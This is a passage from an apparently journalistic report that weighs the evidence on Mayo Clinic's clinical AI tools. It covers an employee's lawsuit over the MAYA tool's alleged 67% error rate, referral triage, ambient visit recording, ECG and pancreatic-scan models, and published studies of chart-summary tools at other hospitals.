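In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, Willett (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that a judge had properly dismissed the retaliation claim of Brook Jackson, who had worked for a company that ran sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. That court covers Texas and neighbouring states, so its decision doesn't bind the judge in Minnesota. But Eto's case has a similar weakness, because many of her concerns were about IRB review and patient privacy, and Mayo can argue that breaking a research rule is different from defrauding the government.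 She would presumably answer that Mayo promised to follow those rules in exchange for the grants.

#### Disability and medical leave

Eto's other two claims have even less to do with MAYA, and a jury could decide both without hearing about an AI model. One is under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which forbids employers to discriminate against workers because of a disability, which can include a mental illness. Eto alleges that Mayo shared details of her condition with managers who had no role in her leave request. The other is under the Family and Medical Leave Act, which gives many employees up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave and forbids employers to obstruct it or punish people for taking it.

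According to Fierce Healthcare, she filed a charge in February 2026 with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination complaints, and received a right-to-sue letter in April. The letter is a routine step before a disability lawsuit and doesn't mean the agency agreed with her.

### Why the court may never decide how accurate MAYA was

Eto could win her retaliation claim even if MAYA got only 2% of its answers wrong, as long as she had good reason to believe the ten reports and Mayo pushed her out for repeating them. If MAYA really did get 67% of its answers wrong and the team hid it, Mayo could still defeat the claim by showing that it would have cut her job anyway to save money. The test, which lawyers call but-for causation, is whether Mayo would have dismissed her if she had never complained.

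MAYA's accuracy could still come up in the lawsuit. Each side can demand documents from the other before a trial, and Eto's lawyers would surely want the study's data and the ten reports. Mayo might want to present the data too, if the data show that the 67% figure was a misunderstanding and that a careful research director should have known it. But courts often let companies keep such documents confidential, and many employment cases settle before trial. Eto is asking for lost pay and benefits, legal costs and damages. None of the press accounts mentions a request that Mayo publish MAYA's results or test the tool again.

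### Mayo's reply and the state of the case

Mayo hasn't publicly answered the allegations one by one. Its spokesperson declined to discuss the lawsuit but told MPR News that Mayo follows the law in its research and builds privacy, security and compliance into its AI work. Hospitals rarely discuss open cases, so Mayo's silence on the 67% figure isn't an admission. But the only public figure for MAYA's accuracy comes from the person suing over it, and Mayo could clarify in one sentence which unit the percentage refers to.

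Mayo has reportedly asked the court to dismiss the case. Paubox, which sells secure email to health care organisations, attributes this to the Post Bulletin, Rochester's newspaper. When deciding such a request, a judge normally assumes the facts in the complaint are true and considers only whether they would amount to a violation of the law. The ruling therefore won't show whether the 67% figure is correct.

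No ruling on the request appears to be public as of early December 2026. Veronica Nannis, a lawyer who works on False Claims Act cases and isn't reported to be involved in this one, told DHInsights that such cases take "two to three years, if they're fast".

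## Other AI systems at Mayo: referrals, visit notes, heart tracings and cancer scans

Record Time and MAYA help staff find information in a patient's written record. Four of Mayo's other AI systems do different work, and the public evidence for them ranges from one patient's story to randomised trials.

| System | Input | Output | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral tool | Faxed referrals from outside doctors | A cover sheet, and a flag if the case looks urgent | Staff who check the sheet and call the patient |
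| Visit notes | A recording of a nurse or doctor with a patient | A draft note | The nurse or doctor, who corrects the draft |
| Heart tracings | About ten seconds of electrical signals from the heart | A warning that a condition is likely | A physician, who may order more tests |
| Pancreas scans | An abdominal CT scan | A warning of raised cancer risk | Researchers for now, and specialists if it reaches practice |

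### Sorting referrals in Arizona

Mayo's Arizona campus receives more than 60,000 referrals a year. According to Firman's *Accelerating Hope*, an article in Mayo's own magazine, faxed referrals ran from a few pages to a hundred, and it used to take two or three people to work out what each one concerned. Since July 2024, generative AI has extracted the main facts and summarised them on a cover sheet, which an employee checks before passing the referral on.

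Mayo publicised the tool much later, in a release titled *From fear to a phone call in 2 hours*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo Clinic triages patient referrals with AI* dates the release to 16 February, and This Week Health's *Mayo Clinic Leveraging GenAI To Facilitate Triage For Patient Referrals* (2026) listed it three days later. The release is about Karen Koellner, who found a lump in her armpit. Her doctor referred her to Mayo, the tool flagged her case as urgent, and Mayo called within two hours. She had stage 3 breast cancer and is now free of it. Her recovery was mostly due to her treatment, and nobody can know whether waiting a few more days would have changed the outcome.

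The only figure for the tool's effect is that Mayo now processes referrals for serious or complex conditions in less than 24 hours. Firman gives no average from before the launch, but Koellner expected to wait up to a week. In Mayo's 2022 poster on appointments, which covered a different group of patients, schedulers contacted patients within two days of a referral. The tool may have saved most of a week or only about a day. Mayo tried it in Phoenix and Rochester and planned to add Jacksonville in 2026, so it could have compared waiting times at campuses with and without the tool.

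Neither of Mayo's articles gives the number of urgent cases the tool has missed. That number matters more than the number of false alarms, because a missed case could delay a cancer patient's care by days or weeks, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of an employee's time sooner than necessary.

Suppose 3,000 of the 60,000 referrals are urgent, and the tool flags 95% of them along with 10% of the rest. It would miss 150 urgent patients and raise 5,700 false alarms. Reviewing the false alarms at five minutes each would take 475 hours a year, about a quarter of one employee's time.

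Mayo could make the tool more cautious, so that it flags 99% of the urgent cases and 20% of the rest. It would then miss only 30 urgent patients but raise 11,400 false alarms. Each extra patient caught would add about 48 false alarms, or four hours of office work. Most people would accept that to get a cancer patient seen sooner. But the tool would be flagging nearly a quarter of all referrals, and staff probably couldn't call that many people within two hours. Past some point, more flags would delay calls to the most urgent patients.

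The employee's check may not catch many of the missed cases, because a cover sheet that omits an urgent biopsy result on page 60 can still look accurate.

### Drafting notes from a recorded visit

Ambient documentation software records a visit and drafts the clinical note from the conversation. Mayo uses Abridge's software. Abridge (2025) announced that about 2,000 Mayo clinicians would get it first, and that Mayo had assessed the quality of the software's notes. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo Clinic picks Abridge for clinical generative AI after rigorous trials* adds that 400 physicians had taken part in a pilot. Neither Mayo nor Abridge seems to have published the assessment's results.

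The nurses' version is a separate project with Abridge and Epic, which Mayo announced in July 2024. Nurses helped to develop it. Duffy wrote that it could "potentially" halve the time they spend typing up visits, which is more than an hour a day, but she gave no measurements.

The best evidence on how much time such software saves comes from other hospitals. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues studied 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems, 1,809 of whom got an AI note-taker (*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, 2026). Mayo wasn't one of the five, but all of them used Epic, and Abridge was one of the three products studied.

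Rotenstein and colleagues compared the change among clinicians who got the software with the change among colleagues who didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. In the raw figures, time spent on notes fell by about seven minutes in the first group and rose by about seven in the second, a gap of about 14 minutes and twice what a before-and-after comparison would have shown. After adjusting for the number of visits and for differences between clinicians, they estimated that the software saved 16.0 minutes, or 10% of the time spent on notes.

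The 16-minute reduction is per eight hours of scheduled patient time. Healthcare in Europe's *Do AI scribes prevent clinician burnout?* calls it "daily", which is right for a physician with eight hours of appointments. A physician who sees patients for only four hours would save about eight minutes.

Total time in the electronic health record fell by 13.4 minutes, a little less than time spent on notes did. Clinicians may have used some of the saved time to check the drafts or answer patients' messages. Their work outside scheduled hours didn't change significantly, and they saw about one more patient every two weeks.

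A halving would be far more than the 10% in this study, but the study doesn't rule it out for Mayo's bedside nurses because it didn't include any. It did include nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who saved an average of 27.6 minutes. A bedside nurse's records contain many short entries about medicines, vital signs and symptoms, and are quite different from a doctor's visit note. How often people use the software also matters. Clinicians who used it for at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes, but only about a third of those with access used it that much.

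The study wasn't randomised, and at four of the five health systems clinicians chose whether to take the software. Those who expected to benefit were probably more likely to sign up. Results may also depend on the product. Rotenstein and colleagues cite a randomised trial of two AI note-takers at one hospital, in which one cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% and the other didn't reduce it.

Callstrom also claims that the software lets nurses spend more time talking to patients. Mayo Clinic's *A Study Of Ambient Listening Technology For Provider* examines how attentive patients think their doctors are when the doctors use the software. It covers primary care doctors in Jacksonville, not nurses, and Mayo lists no publications from it.

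### Recording patients in the emergency room

Mayo records patients' conversations with nurses, including in emergency rooms, unless the patient objects. Cox (2026) reported this in *Mayo Clinic is Using AI to Listen to Emergency Room Visits* for the technology news site 404 Media. Someone who had taken their elderly father to the emergency room gave Cox a photo of a notice saying that Mayo "would like to record interactions between you and your nurse". They had spotted the notice about halfway through the visit, and their father hadn't read it. It was the size of a sheet of printer paper and wasn't close to the bed or the visitors' chairs.

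This is one visitor's account of one notice. The visitor didn't talk to the staff about it, and nurses elsewhere may well tell patients that they are recording. But an opt-out system works only for people who know they can opt out, and emergency room patients are often in pain, confused or unconscious.

Neither Mayo nor Abridge responded to Cox, and Mayo doesn't appear to have answered the criticism since. Mayo told Duffy in July that it builds privacy into its AI work, but that reply was about Eto's lawsuit.

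There is a reasonable case for recording patients unless they opt out, rather than asking them to opt in. Nurses have always written down what patients tell them without asking permission, and they should not have to collect signatures while a patient is having a heart attack. But a recording captures far more than a nurse would write down, including what relatives say. Penn Medicine's providers record with the patient's consent, and patients can stop the recording at any time, according to its *Ambient documentation (AI scribe) frequently asked questions (FAQs)*. A nurse could explain the recording to most emergency patients in about five seconds.

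Patients may also find it hard to check a note against the recording. In one of the first decisions on the subject, a Washington judge ruled that patients have no right to the audio, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*.

Emergency rooms are difficult places for this software. Cox cites a study in which AI notes were much worse than human ones when there was background noise or people wore masks. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns that the software can leave out details, invent them or attribute them to the wrong person. For example, if a woman at her father's bedside mentions she is allergic to penicillin, the draft might list the allergy as his.

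The nurse should notice this when she reads the draft. If she doesn't, the error becomes part of his record. The next hospital then receives it in his outside medical records, and a tool like Record Time could repeat it.

### Heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical signals through electrodes on the skin. Mayo has developed AI that looks for ECG patterns people usually can't see. One algorithm estimates whether a patient has or will develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots and strokes. Atrial fibrillation often comes and goes, so an ECG taken between episodes can look normal to a cardiologist.

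Another algorithm checks ECGs for signs of a weak heart, defined as an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pushes out with each beat. A heart ultrasound can measure it directly but takes more time and equipment than an ECG. According to Cardiovascular Business, the developers built the algorithm using more than 100,000 ECGs and 100,000 heart ultrasounds, so it could learn which tracings tend to come from weak hearts.

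Mayo tested both algorithms on its own patients some years ago. In the EAGLE trial, published in 2021, it randomly assigned 120 primary care teams, with 22,641 patients, to work with or without the weak-pump algorithm's results. Physicians who had the results diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients within 90 days, compared with 1.6% for the others. The trial is strong evidence because it measured what physicians found in ordinary practice, but it did not show that the patients lived longer.

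In the BEAGLE study, published in 2022, 1,003 patients with no known atrial fibrillation wore heart monitors for up to 30 days. The monitors detected the condition in 7.6% of patients the algorithm had rated high-risk and 1.6% of those it had rated low-risk. The algorithm was clearly useful for choosing whom to monitor. But a high rating is a reason for further testing rather than treatment, because more than nine in ten high-risk patients had no atrial fibrillation while they wore the monitor.

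#### What the FDA has cleared

Anumana, a company that Mayo co-founded, turns these algorithms into products. The FDA first cleared the weak-pump algorithm in 2023, according to ICT&health's *Inside Mayo Clinic’s 150 AI models* (2026), and cleared a newer version on 28 July 2025, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025). In a retrospective study of 16,000 patients, the original version correctly identified 84.5% of patients with a weak heart pump (its sensitivity) and 83.6% of those without one (its specificity), according to MedTech Dive.

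In April 2026, Anumana listed two other cleared algorithms, for pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the lungs) and cardiac amyloidosis (a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart), but none for atrial fibrillation. Mayo Clinic's *A Study Of ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Software-as-Medical Devices* describes the ongoing validation of Anumana's algorithm for atrial fibrillation. The study needs ECGs without atrial fibrillation from up to 10,000 patients per site, and a follow-up visit three years later. So when Duffy reported that Mayo had "successfully used" AI to predict atrial fibrillation, she was probably describing research rather than a product that other hospitals could buy.

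The FDA has published details of how Anumana trained and tested the amyloidosis algorithm that the agency cleared (FDA, 2026). Anumana trained it on ECGs from 4,251 patients with the disease and 45,730 without, then tested it on 25,525 patient records from four health systems. The algorithm reached 78.9% sensitivity and 91.2% specificity, meeting the company's advance targets of at least 75% and 80%. Accuracy varied between the health systems, so each hospital has good reason to check the algorithm on its own patients.

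The algorithm misses about one in five patients with the disease. The FDA therefore says that it can't diagnose the disease alone and that a negative result should not stop doctors from investigating a high-risk patient. The FDA cleared the algorithm as substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, Anumana's own weak-pump algorithm. Clearance doesn't mean that anyone has shown that patients do better when doctors use it.

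The FDA also agreed in advance on how Anumana may update the algorithm. A new version meant to be more accurate must have higher sensitivity and specificity than the old one, and at least 20% of the test data must be new. Mayo doesn't seem to have published a similar rule for replacing the language model in Record Time.

### Finding pancreatic cancer before anyone can see it

Pancreatic cancer usually causes no symptoms until it has spread. Callstrom told Duffy that about 9% of patients diagnosed that late survive five years. Mayo's model, REDMOD, analyses CT scans ordered for other reasons. It outlines the pancreas automatically, then measures hundreds of features of the tissue's texture and structure, according to Mayo Clinic. It is meant to warn of raised risk before a tumour is visible, especially in high-risk patients such as people who recently developed diabetes.

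To test it, Mayo's researchers collected old scans from 219 patients who later developed pancreatic cancer. Radiologists had originally read all the scans as normal, and a quarter were taken more than two years before diagnosis. The comparison group was 1,243 people, matched by age, sex and scan date, who hadn't developed the disease up to three years later, according to BMJ Group, the study's publisher.

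REDMOD flagged 73% of the scans from people who later had cancer, a median of 475 days (about 16 months) before diagnosis. Two radiologists who reviewed the same scans flagged 38.9%. For scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD flagged 68% and the radiologists 23%. When patients had a second scan some months apart, its result was the same about nine times in ten.

These results are impressive because the radiologists were looking for something nearly invisible. But Mayo's announcement calls the radiologists "specialists" and BMJ Group's calls them "experienced", whereas Diagnostic Imaging (2026) specifies that they had three years of experience after residency. Neither announcement gives the share of healthy people the radiologists flagged, which matters because anyone can find more cancers by flagging more scans. REDMOD's lead is smaller than it looks if the radiologists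 raised far fewer false alarms than it did.

#### False alarms in a rare disease

REDMOD's specificity was 81.1%, so it wrongly flagged 18.9% of the people who didn't develop cancer. In a public set of 80 scans, it wrongly flagged 12.5%.

The effect of REDMOD's 18.9% false-positive rate depends on how common pancreatic cancer is among the people scanned. About 15% of the patients in the study later developed it. With cancer that common, roughly 40% of the people REDMOD flagged would be future cancer patients. Pancreatic cancer is far rarer among ordinary patients who have an abdominal scan. The table compares 100,000 ordinary patients with 100,000 high-risk patients. It assumes that 100 of the ordinary patients and 3,000 of the high-risk patients have an early cancer.

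| | Ordinary patients | High-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Early cancers | 100 | 3,000 |
| Cancers flagged (73%) | 73 | 2,190 |
| Cancers missed | 27 | 810 |
| False alarms (18.9% of the rest) | 18,881 | 18,333 |
| Share of flagged patients with cancer | 0.4%, or 1 in 260 | 10.7%, or 1 in 9 |

REDMOD finds 30 times as many cancers in the high-risk group, with almost the same number of false alarms. BMJ Group therefore stresses that it needs testing in high-risk patients before it is widely used.

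A false alarm is also worse here than with an ECG. A physician can check a suspected weak heart with a painless ultrasound and reassure the patient the same week. If REDMOD flags a pancreas that looks normal, another scan may look normal too. Doctors can't easily take a sample from a tumour they can't see, and removing part of the pancreas is a major operation. They would probably repeat the scans for months or years while the patient worried about having cancer, though 259 out of 260 people flagged in the ordinary group don't have it.

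*Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* reports that another AI model, PANDA, had a specificity of 99.9% in a retrospective evaluation of 20,530 patients. At that rate, it would raise about 100 false alarms among the 100,000 ordinary patients. The comparison isn't quite fair, since PANDA mostly looks for tumours that are already visible, which is easier. But a model probably has to be about that accurate before hospitals can run it on every scan.

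#### The trial under way

Mayo is now testing whether AI scan reading works in practice, in a trial called AI-PACED. Participants are aged 50 to 85, developed diabetes within the previous 180 days and have a high score on a test of pancreatic cancer risk, according to Mayo Clinic's *AI-Augmented Imaging For Early Detection Of Pancreatic Cancer*. They choose which of three groups to join. The first group has CT scans and blood tests at the start, after six months and after a year. The second has only the blood tests. For the third, researchers only follow patients' medical records. Follow-up lasts up to 36 months in all three groups, according to the National Cancer Institute.

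The trial will measure false positives and the extra tests they lead to, which the first study couldn't do. But it is a feasibility study with 100 participants that began on 24 March 2026, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *A Screening Program to Improve the Early Detection of Sporadic Pancreatic Cancer*. If 3% of them have an early cancer, as in the table, that is three people, and perhaps only one will choose the scans. One or two cases are too few to tell whether the AI finds most cancers, let alone whether it saves lives. Letting patients choose their group is another weakness, because people who feel unwell may be more likely to pick the scans.

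Even a larger trial would have to compare how many people die in randomly assigned groups, not just how long patients survive after diagnosis. Earlier diagnosis can lengthen that survival time without delaying death, which researchers call lead-time bias. Suppose a man will die of pancreatic cancer in June 2030 whatever his doctors do. If they diagnose him in January 2029, he survives for 17 months. If AI finds the cancer 16 months earlier, he survives for 33 months after diagnosis but still dies in June 2030.

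According to BMJ Group, the researchers cite modelling in which survival would more than double if 50% of pancreatic cancers were found before they spread, instead of 10%. But *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review from October 2026, found no evidence that using any AI model for pancreatic scans had yet improved survival.

### Why a diagnosis is easier to score than a summary

Researchers could calculate REDMOD's sensitivity because they already knew which patients had developed cancer. To identify a weak heart pump, they can measure the ejection fraction with an ultrasound and check whether it falls below a fixed cutoff, such as 40%.

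These answers can be wrong. Cardiac amyloidosis often goes undiagnosed, so some patients counted as the algorithm's false alarms may have the disease. Someone in REDMOD's comparison group could also develop cancer in the fourth year. But such errors are limited, and longer follow-up or more testing can reduce them.

Mayo could score its referral tool in much the same way, by listing the patients from Arizona whom it later diagnosed with cancer and counting how many the tool had flagged. The tool has been in use for more than two years, so Mayo should have plenty of cases. Visit notes are harder to score. The recording shows what the patient said, but clinicians can disagree about how much of it belongs in the note.

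No later event shows whether a summary of outside medical records was right, and clinicians often disagree about which omissions matter, as the two reviewers in the OmitEHR study did. A claim that Record Time includes 73% of the important facts would therefore mean much less than REDMOD's 73%.

Mayo could still test the parts of a summary that have a right answer. Staff could read a few hundred old files in full, then check whether Record Time listed every drug allergy, dated the latest scan correctly and left out medicines that a doctor had stopped. This would catch errors like the misdated penicillin letter.

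## What studies of similar tools at other hospitals found

In the summer of 2020, Stanford University tested AI on scanned outside medical records, using questions that had a right answer. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence System to Optimize Clinician Review* (Chi, Chi and colleagues, 2021) describes software that did much of what Record Time does but couldn't write a summary. It split a faxed referral file into separate documents, sorted them by type and date, and put the laboratory results in a table. Clinicians saw this outline next to the original PDF, with links to the pages.

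Twelve gastroenterology physicians and fellows each answered 22 questions about one patient's record with the software and 22 about another patient's without it. They took an average of 10.5 minutes with the software, 18% less than the 12.8 minutes they took without it. With the software, 83.7% of their answers were correct, compared with 86.0% without it.

### What a test with twelve clinicians can rule out

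The clinicians gave 264 answers with the software and 264 without, so those percentages mean about 221 and 227 correct answers. Chi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy, but a test this small could easily miss one. Judging by their published margins of error, the software could have made the clinicians' accuracy anywhere from about 8 percentage points worse to 4 points better. That range rules out a large harm, such as a doubling of wrong answers, but not an extra wrong answer or two per patient.

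Rare mistakes are even harder to detect. If software made a dangerous error in one out of 200 answers, a sample of 264 answers would have a 27% chance of containing no such errors.

The small number of records was a bigger limitation than the small number of clinicians. All 12 clinicians worked from the same four patients' files, 136 pages in total, so adding more clinicians wouldn't have shown how the software handles other patients' files. The files were also fairly legible, because Chi and colleagues had removed 15 of the original 60 for poor scans. Mayo can't exclude patients' files for that reason.

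The software dated 87.5% of the pages correctly. At that rate, about five of the 41 pages that Mayo's average heart patient brought would have a wrong date. Newer models would probably do better.

Afterwards, the clinicians estimated that the software would save them between five and 30 minutes with a new patient, the same range that Ryu gave for Record Time. Their average estimate was 14.5 minutes. In the timed test, the software had saved 2.3 minutes, and answering all 22 questions without it had taken less than 13 minutes. The clinicians were thinking of real visits, which can require more reading than the 22 questions did, so the estimates don't strictly contradict the test result. But the clinicians had used the software on only one test record, so they were mostly guessing.

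### What Epic's logs showed

Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, could compare clinicians' opinions of a summary tool with Epic's logs of how long they spent reviewing records. Epic had built the tool into its EHR, and 22 clinicians at NYU Langone Health in New York volunteered to try it. When they opened a patient's chart, they saw a short summary that a version of GPT-4 had written from notes in the chart.

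For the 17 clinicians with complete logs, average review time fell by 18 seconds per visit, from 3 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 4 seconds. That would save six minutes a day for someone who sees 20 patients. The change wasn't statistically significant, and six of the 17 took longer than before. Yet 55% of the clinicians said the summaries saved them time. Only 32% thought their overall efficiency had improved, which is perhaps more consistent with the logs.

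The logs covered more than 16,000 visits, but the comparison depended on 17 people and had no control group. The first period ran from August to October and the second from December to February, so a change in the kinds of patients could have hidden a real saving or made one appear where there was none.

The six clinicians who had been spending more than 3.4 minutes on each patient's record saved the most time. Their average fell by 49 seconds, from 5:58 to 5:09, while the other 11 saved one second. Chi and colleagues found a similar pattern at Stanford, where the clinicians who took longest without the software saved the most with it.

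People who read more have more time to save, but part of this pattern would appear even if the tools did nothing. A clinician who happened to see complicated patients in the autumn would look slow then and faster in the winter, an effect called regression to the mean. In the Stanford test, a clinician who got the harder file without the software would look slow and appear to save a lot of time.

NYU's clinicians also left feedback on 444 summaries. They marked 19% as too short or missing important information and 3% as containing inaccurate or made-up information. One summary stated that a patient was not taking a blood thinner when they were. A few other reported errors were correct, but the clinician had overlooked the information in the record. About 23% of the clinicians said they sometimes skipped the full notes because they had the summary.

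A much larger test of Epic's tool should give a clearer answer. The University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 284 outpatient physicians to use the summaries or work as usual for 90 days, according to UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*. Tundra Space's copy of the listing gives a start date of 23 February 2026 and a planned finish in May. UCLA doesn't appear to have published the results. The trial mainly tests whether the tool reduces physicians' mental workload, so it may not establish how many minutes they save.

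### Duke's randomised trial of Scout

Duke University has published the best evidence so far on how much time such a tool can save. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues asked 20 people from seven specialties to complete ten cases each, five with Scout and five with the EHR alone. Scout searches a patient's record and cites a source for each claim. Each person was randomly assigned to start with or without Scout. This design, called a crossover trial, compares each person's work with and without the tool, so differences in speed between people matter less.

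The cases were realistic hospital tasks. Before a meeting about a cancer patient, for example, a participant had to fill in the tumour's type and stage, the sites of active disease, and the start and end dates of earlier treatments. Participants using Scout had to check its output, and their time included typing the request and waiting for the answer.

Scout cut the time for a typical case from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, a saving of 37.6% (margin of error 31% to 44%). Senior physicians then scored the completed forms without knowing which ones involved Scout. On a scale of 0 to 10, forms completed with Scout scored 0.84 points higher for completeness and about the same for accuracy and relevance. The margin of error for accuracy rules out an average drop of more than about 0.2 points, so this is much stronger evidence than Stanford's 2021 test provided that saving time didn't lower quality.

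*Meet Scout*, a page by the tool's developer, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, rounds the saving up to 40%. It also claims that Scout's users "match the quality of expert outputs". The trial compared the same people's work with and without Scout, and participants included trainees and transplant coordinators as well as senior physicians. According to the page, Scout can also do in one to three minutes what normally takes hours. The trial's tasks took about ten minutes by hand, though Scout may save more on longer tasks, as Gao and colleagues expect.

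A form also makes the work easier for software because it lists exactly what to find, while a physician preparing for a third opinion must first decide what matters. The trial had other limits. One physician in each specialty wrote the cases and scored the results, and the institute that built Scout ran the trial. The cases came from Duke's own patient charts, so most of the text was probably cleaner than faxed records.

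#### Scout's errors

Gao and colleagues ran an automated check on 70 of Scout's outputs. It flagged 51 statements as unsupported, but flagged none in 47 of the outputs. They then checked 187 statements about five patients by hand. The automated check had flagged 17 of these, but the record supported 11 of those 17.

Of the remaining six statements, two were true but lacked a proper citation. The other four were wrong, which is about 2% of the 187 statements and nearly one error per patient. Scout had not invented any of them. Its mistakes included using outdated information that a newer document contradicted and putting symptoms in the wrong list. Outdated information is probably the bigger worry for outside medical records, because software can easily misdate them.

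Five patients are too few to establish an error rate. The manual check didn't cover omissions, although the physicians' completeness scores offer some reassurance about them.

#### What happened when thousands of people used it

Duke opened Scout to most of its physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in July 2026. By early August, 2,635 people, including earlier users, had used it for 80,465 tasks. Yeh and colleagues studied how people used Scout in this period but didn't measure its speed or accuracy again. In a survey of 100 early users, people described saving five to 15 minutes per patient on chart review, more than the 3.6 minutes saved in the trial. Their tasks may have been longer than those in the trial, but nobody timed them. Of the early users Duke could follow for six months, 46% were still using Scout in the sixth month.

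In May 2026, Duke also found a fault that the trial hadn't revealed. Part of Scout's search could fail midway through a task, and Scout could then, in principle, write an answer without evidence. Scout checked for evidence too early to detect the failure, so the developers moved the check to just before Scout writes its answer.

Cost also affected how much of the record Scout searched. The median cost of a task was $1.51 when it covered a patient's whole history and $0.13 when it covered the last 30 days. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced the whole-history option with a two-year window. Two years may be enough for a routine follow-up visit, but the search would miss a 1998 heart valve operation or a 2011 drug reaction. Mayo would need a longer window for patients who want a third opinion on an old illness. Since the cost of a task at Duke has fallen sharply, a hospital could probably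 afford to search the whole record for its most complicated patients.

### Stanford's ChatEHR and its assumed ten minutes

Stanford Medicine built ChatEHR to let its staff ask questions about a patient's record or request a summary. It made the tool available to about 7,000 physicians and other clinicians in September 2025. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,075 users and 23,000 sessions in the first three months. By July 2026, ChatEHR had more than 3,400 users and 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page.

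Shah and colleagues ran an automated check on 719 of its summaries. On average, a summary contained 0.73 claims with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one such claim, so most of the errors were in the other half. People who reviewed errors from the pilot found that the model often confused the order of events or mixed up numbers such as laboratory results.

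These figures may be too high. Duke borrowed Stanford's instructions for its own automated check, and 11 of the 17 statements it flagged turned out to be fine. If Stanford's check was wrong as often, the true figure would be about 0.8 false claims per summary instead of 2.3. Duke's sample was tiny, so this is only a rough guess, and it doesn't include omissions.

In *Are We Deploying AI Algorithms Without Appropriate Oversight?*, a column for Mayo Clinic Platform, Halamka and Cerrato wrote that Stanford "only discovered" this many errors and praised its precautions. "Only" seems generous for more than two false claims in a summary, but they're right to credit Stanford for publishing a rate at all.

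Stanford's figure for time saved is based on an assumption by Shah and colleagues that each query saves ten minutes of searching. With about 100 people a day making three queries each, that comes to 50 hours a day. They valued this time at $120 an hour, or about $2.2 million a year, a total that requires the same savings every day, including weekends.

Ten minutes is a lot to save on one question, given that Scout saved only 3.6 minutes on a whole form. With 3.6 minutes instead, the same calculation gives a saving of about $800,000 a year. That is still far more than the roughly $20,000 a year Stanford pays for the language models, so ChatEHR could be well worth having, though developers' salaries add to the cost.

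More than half of ChatEHR sessions used records from other hospitals, which Stanford received electronically through exchange networks. Once users had these records, they immediately asked for scanned documents too. Stanford also uses ChatEHR to sort orthopaedic referrals. Shah Lab reports that the tool has processed more than 4,700 documents for this work and saves at least 1.7 staff hours a day, but doesn't explain on its page how Stanford measured this.

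### A breast surgery clinic's outside records

The closest published match to Record Time is a tool at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. New breast cancer patients often arrive with reports of scans, biopsies and consultations done elsewhere. Staff compile the reports into a PDF and, much as Mayo's nurses do, a physician assistant summarises it before the patient sees the surgeon. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, Park, Sather and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o with retrieval-augmented generation could write that summary.

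They first compared the tool's summaries of 50 charts with ones that physician assistants had written. The tool did well on mammograms, where its information was 94% accurate and 92% complete. For MRI scans, its information was 83% accurate but only 44% complete. Twelve of the patients still needed more tests, and the tool correctly identified those tests for only five of them.

After some changes to the tool, the clinic tried it on 62 consecutive patients in September 2025. Clinicians rated 84% of the summaries highly for accuracy but only 55% highly for thoroughness. They reported errors in 25 summaries (40%). Park and colleagues classed 13 errors, about one for every five patients, as serious enough to affect treatment.

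One summary put the cancer in the wrong breast, though surgeons normally check the side several times before operating. Another reported abnormal cells as cancer, and a third described the lymph nodes in the armpit as clear although they had not been scanned. Most of the imaging errors were omissions, such as a missing screening mammogram. In four cases, the tool left out its citations, mostly around the time of a system update.

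Nobody timed the work, and the clinicians' opinions about whether the tool saved time were lukewarm. Of the eight people who answered the final survey, only one agreed that it did, while two disagreed. One wrote that preparing a chart took "about the same amount of time, maybe slightly less". The tool saved typing, but staff had to proofread its text and then rearrange it because surgeons wanted their notes in different formats.

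GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes. It's also hard to judge how bad a 40% error rate is, because the 50-chart comparison treated physician assistants' summaries as the standard and so didn't measure how often they make mistakes working alone. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, physicians rated summaries of invented primary care records, each short enough to read in about seven minutes, without knowing who had written the summaries. They rated the clinicians' slightly higher overall, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00 for GPT-4's, but GPT-4 was less likely to omit important information.

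### Why people report bigger savings than researchers measure

Physicians' impressions also differed from the measured results in a study of heart failure summaries at the same Boston hospital. Seven of the eight physicians in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* thought the summaries would save them time. Physicians took 9.45 minutes to answer questions about a patient with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who relied more on the summaries did finish faster, but they chose when to rely on them and may have done so more often for easier patients.

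The physicians also sped up with practice, from 12.5 minutes on their first patient to 8.6 on their last. This effect was more than four times as large as the difference between working with and without a summary. The researchers alternated the two conditions to keep practice from distorting the result. Someone who starts using a new tool at work doesn't alternate this way, and may credit the tool for improvement that came from practice.

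People also find it hard to estimate how long they would have taken without a tool. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 252 physicians, 86.5% of whom believed they were spending less time on documentation. Overall, their beliefs were unrelated to the measured change in time. That study was about note-writing software, but there is little reason to think physicians judge their reading time any better.

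One likely cause is that less effort feels like less time. Scout's users reported much lower mental demand, and its median response time across Duke was about 40 seconds. Waiting 40 seconds for an answer is much more pleasant than clicking through notes for 40 seconds. Physicians may also remember the occasional long record that the software sorted out very well and forget the more numerous ordinary cases where it made no difference.

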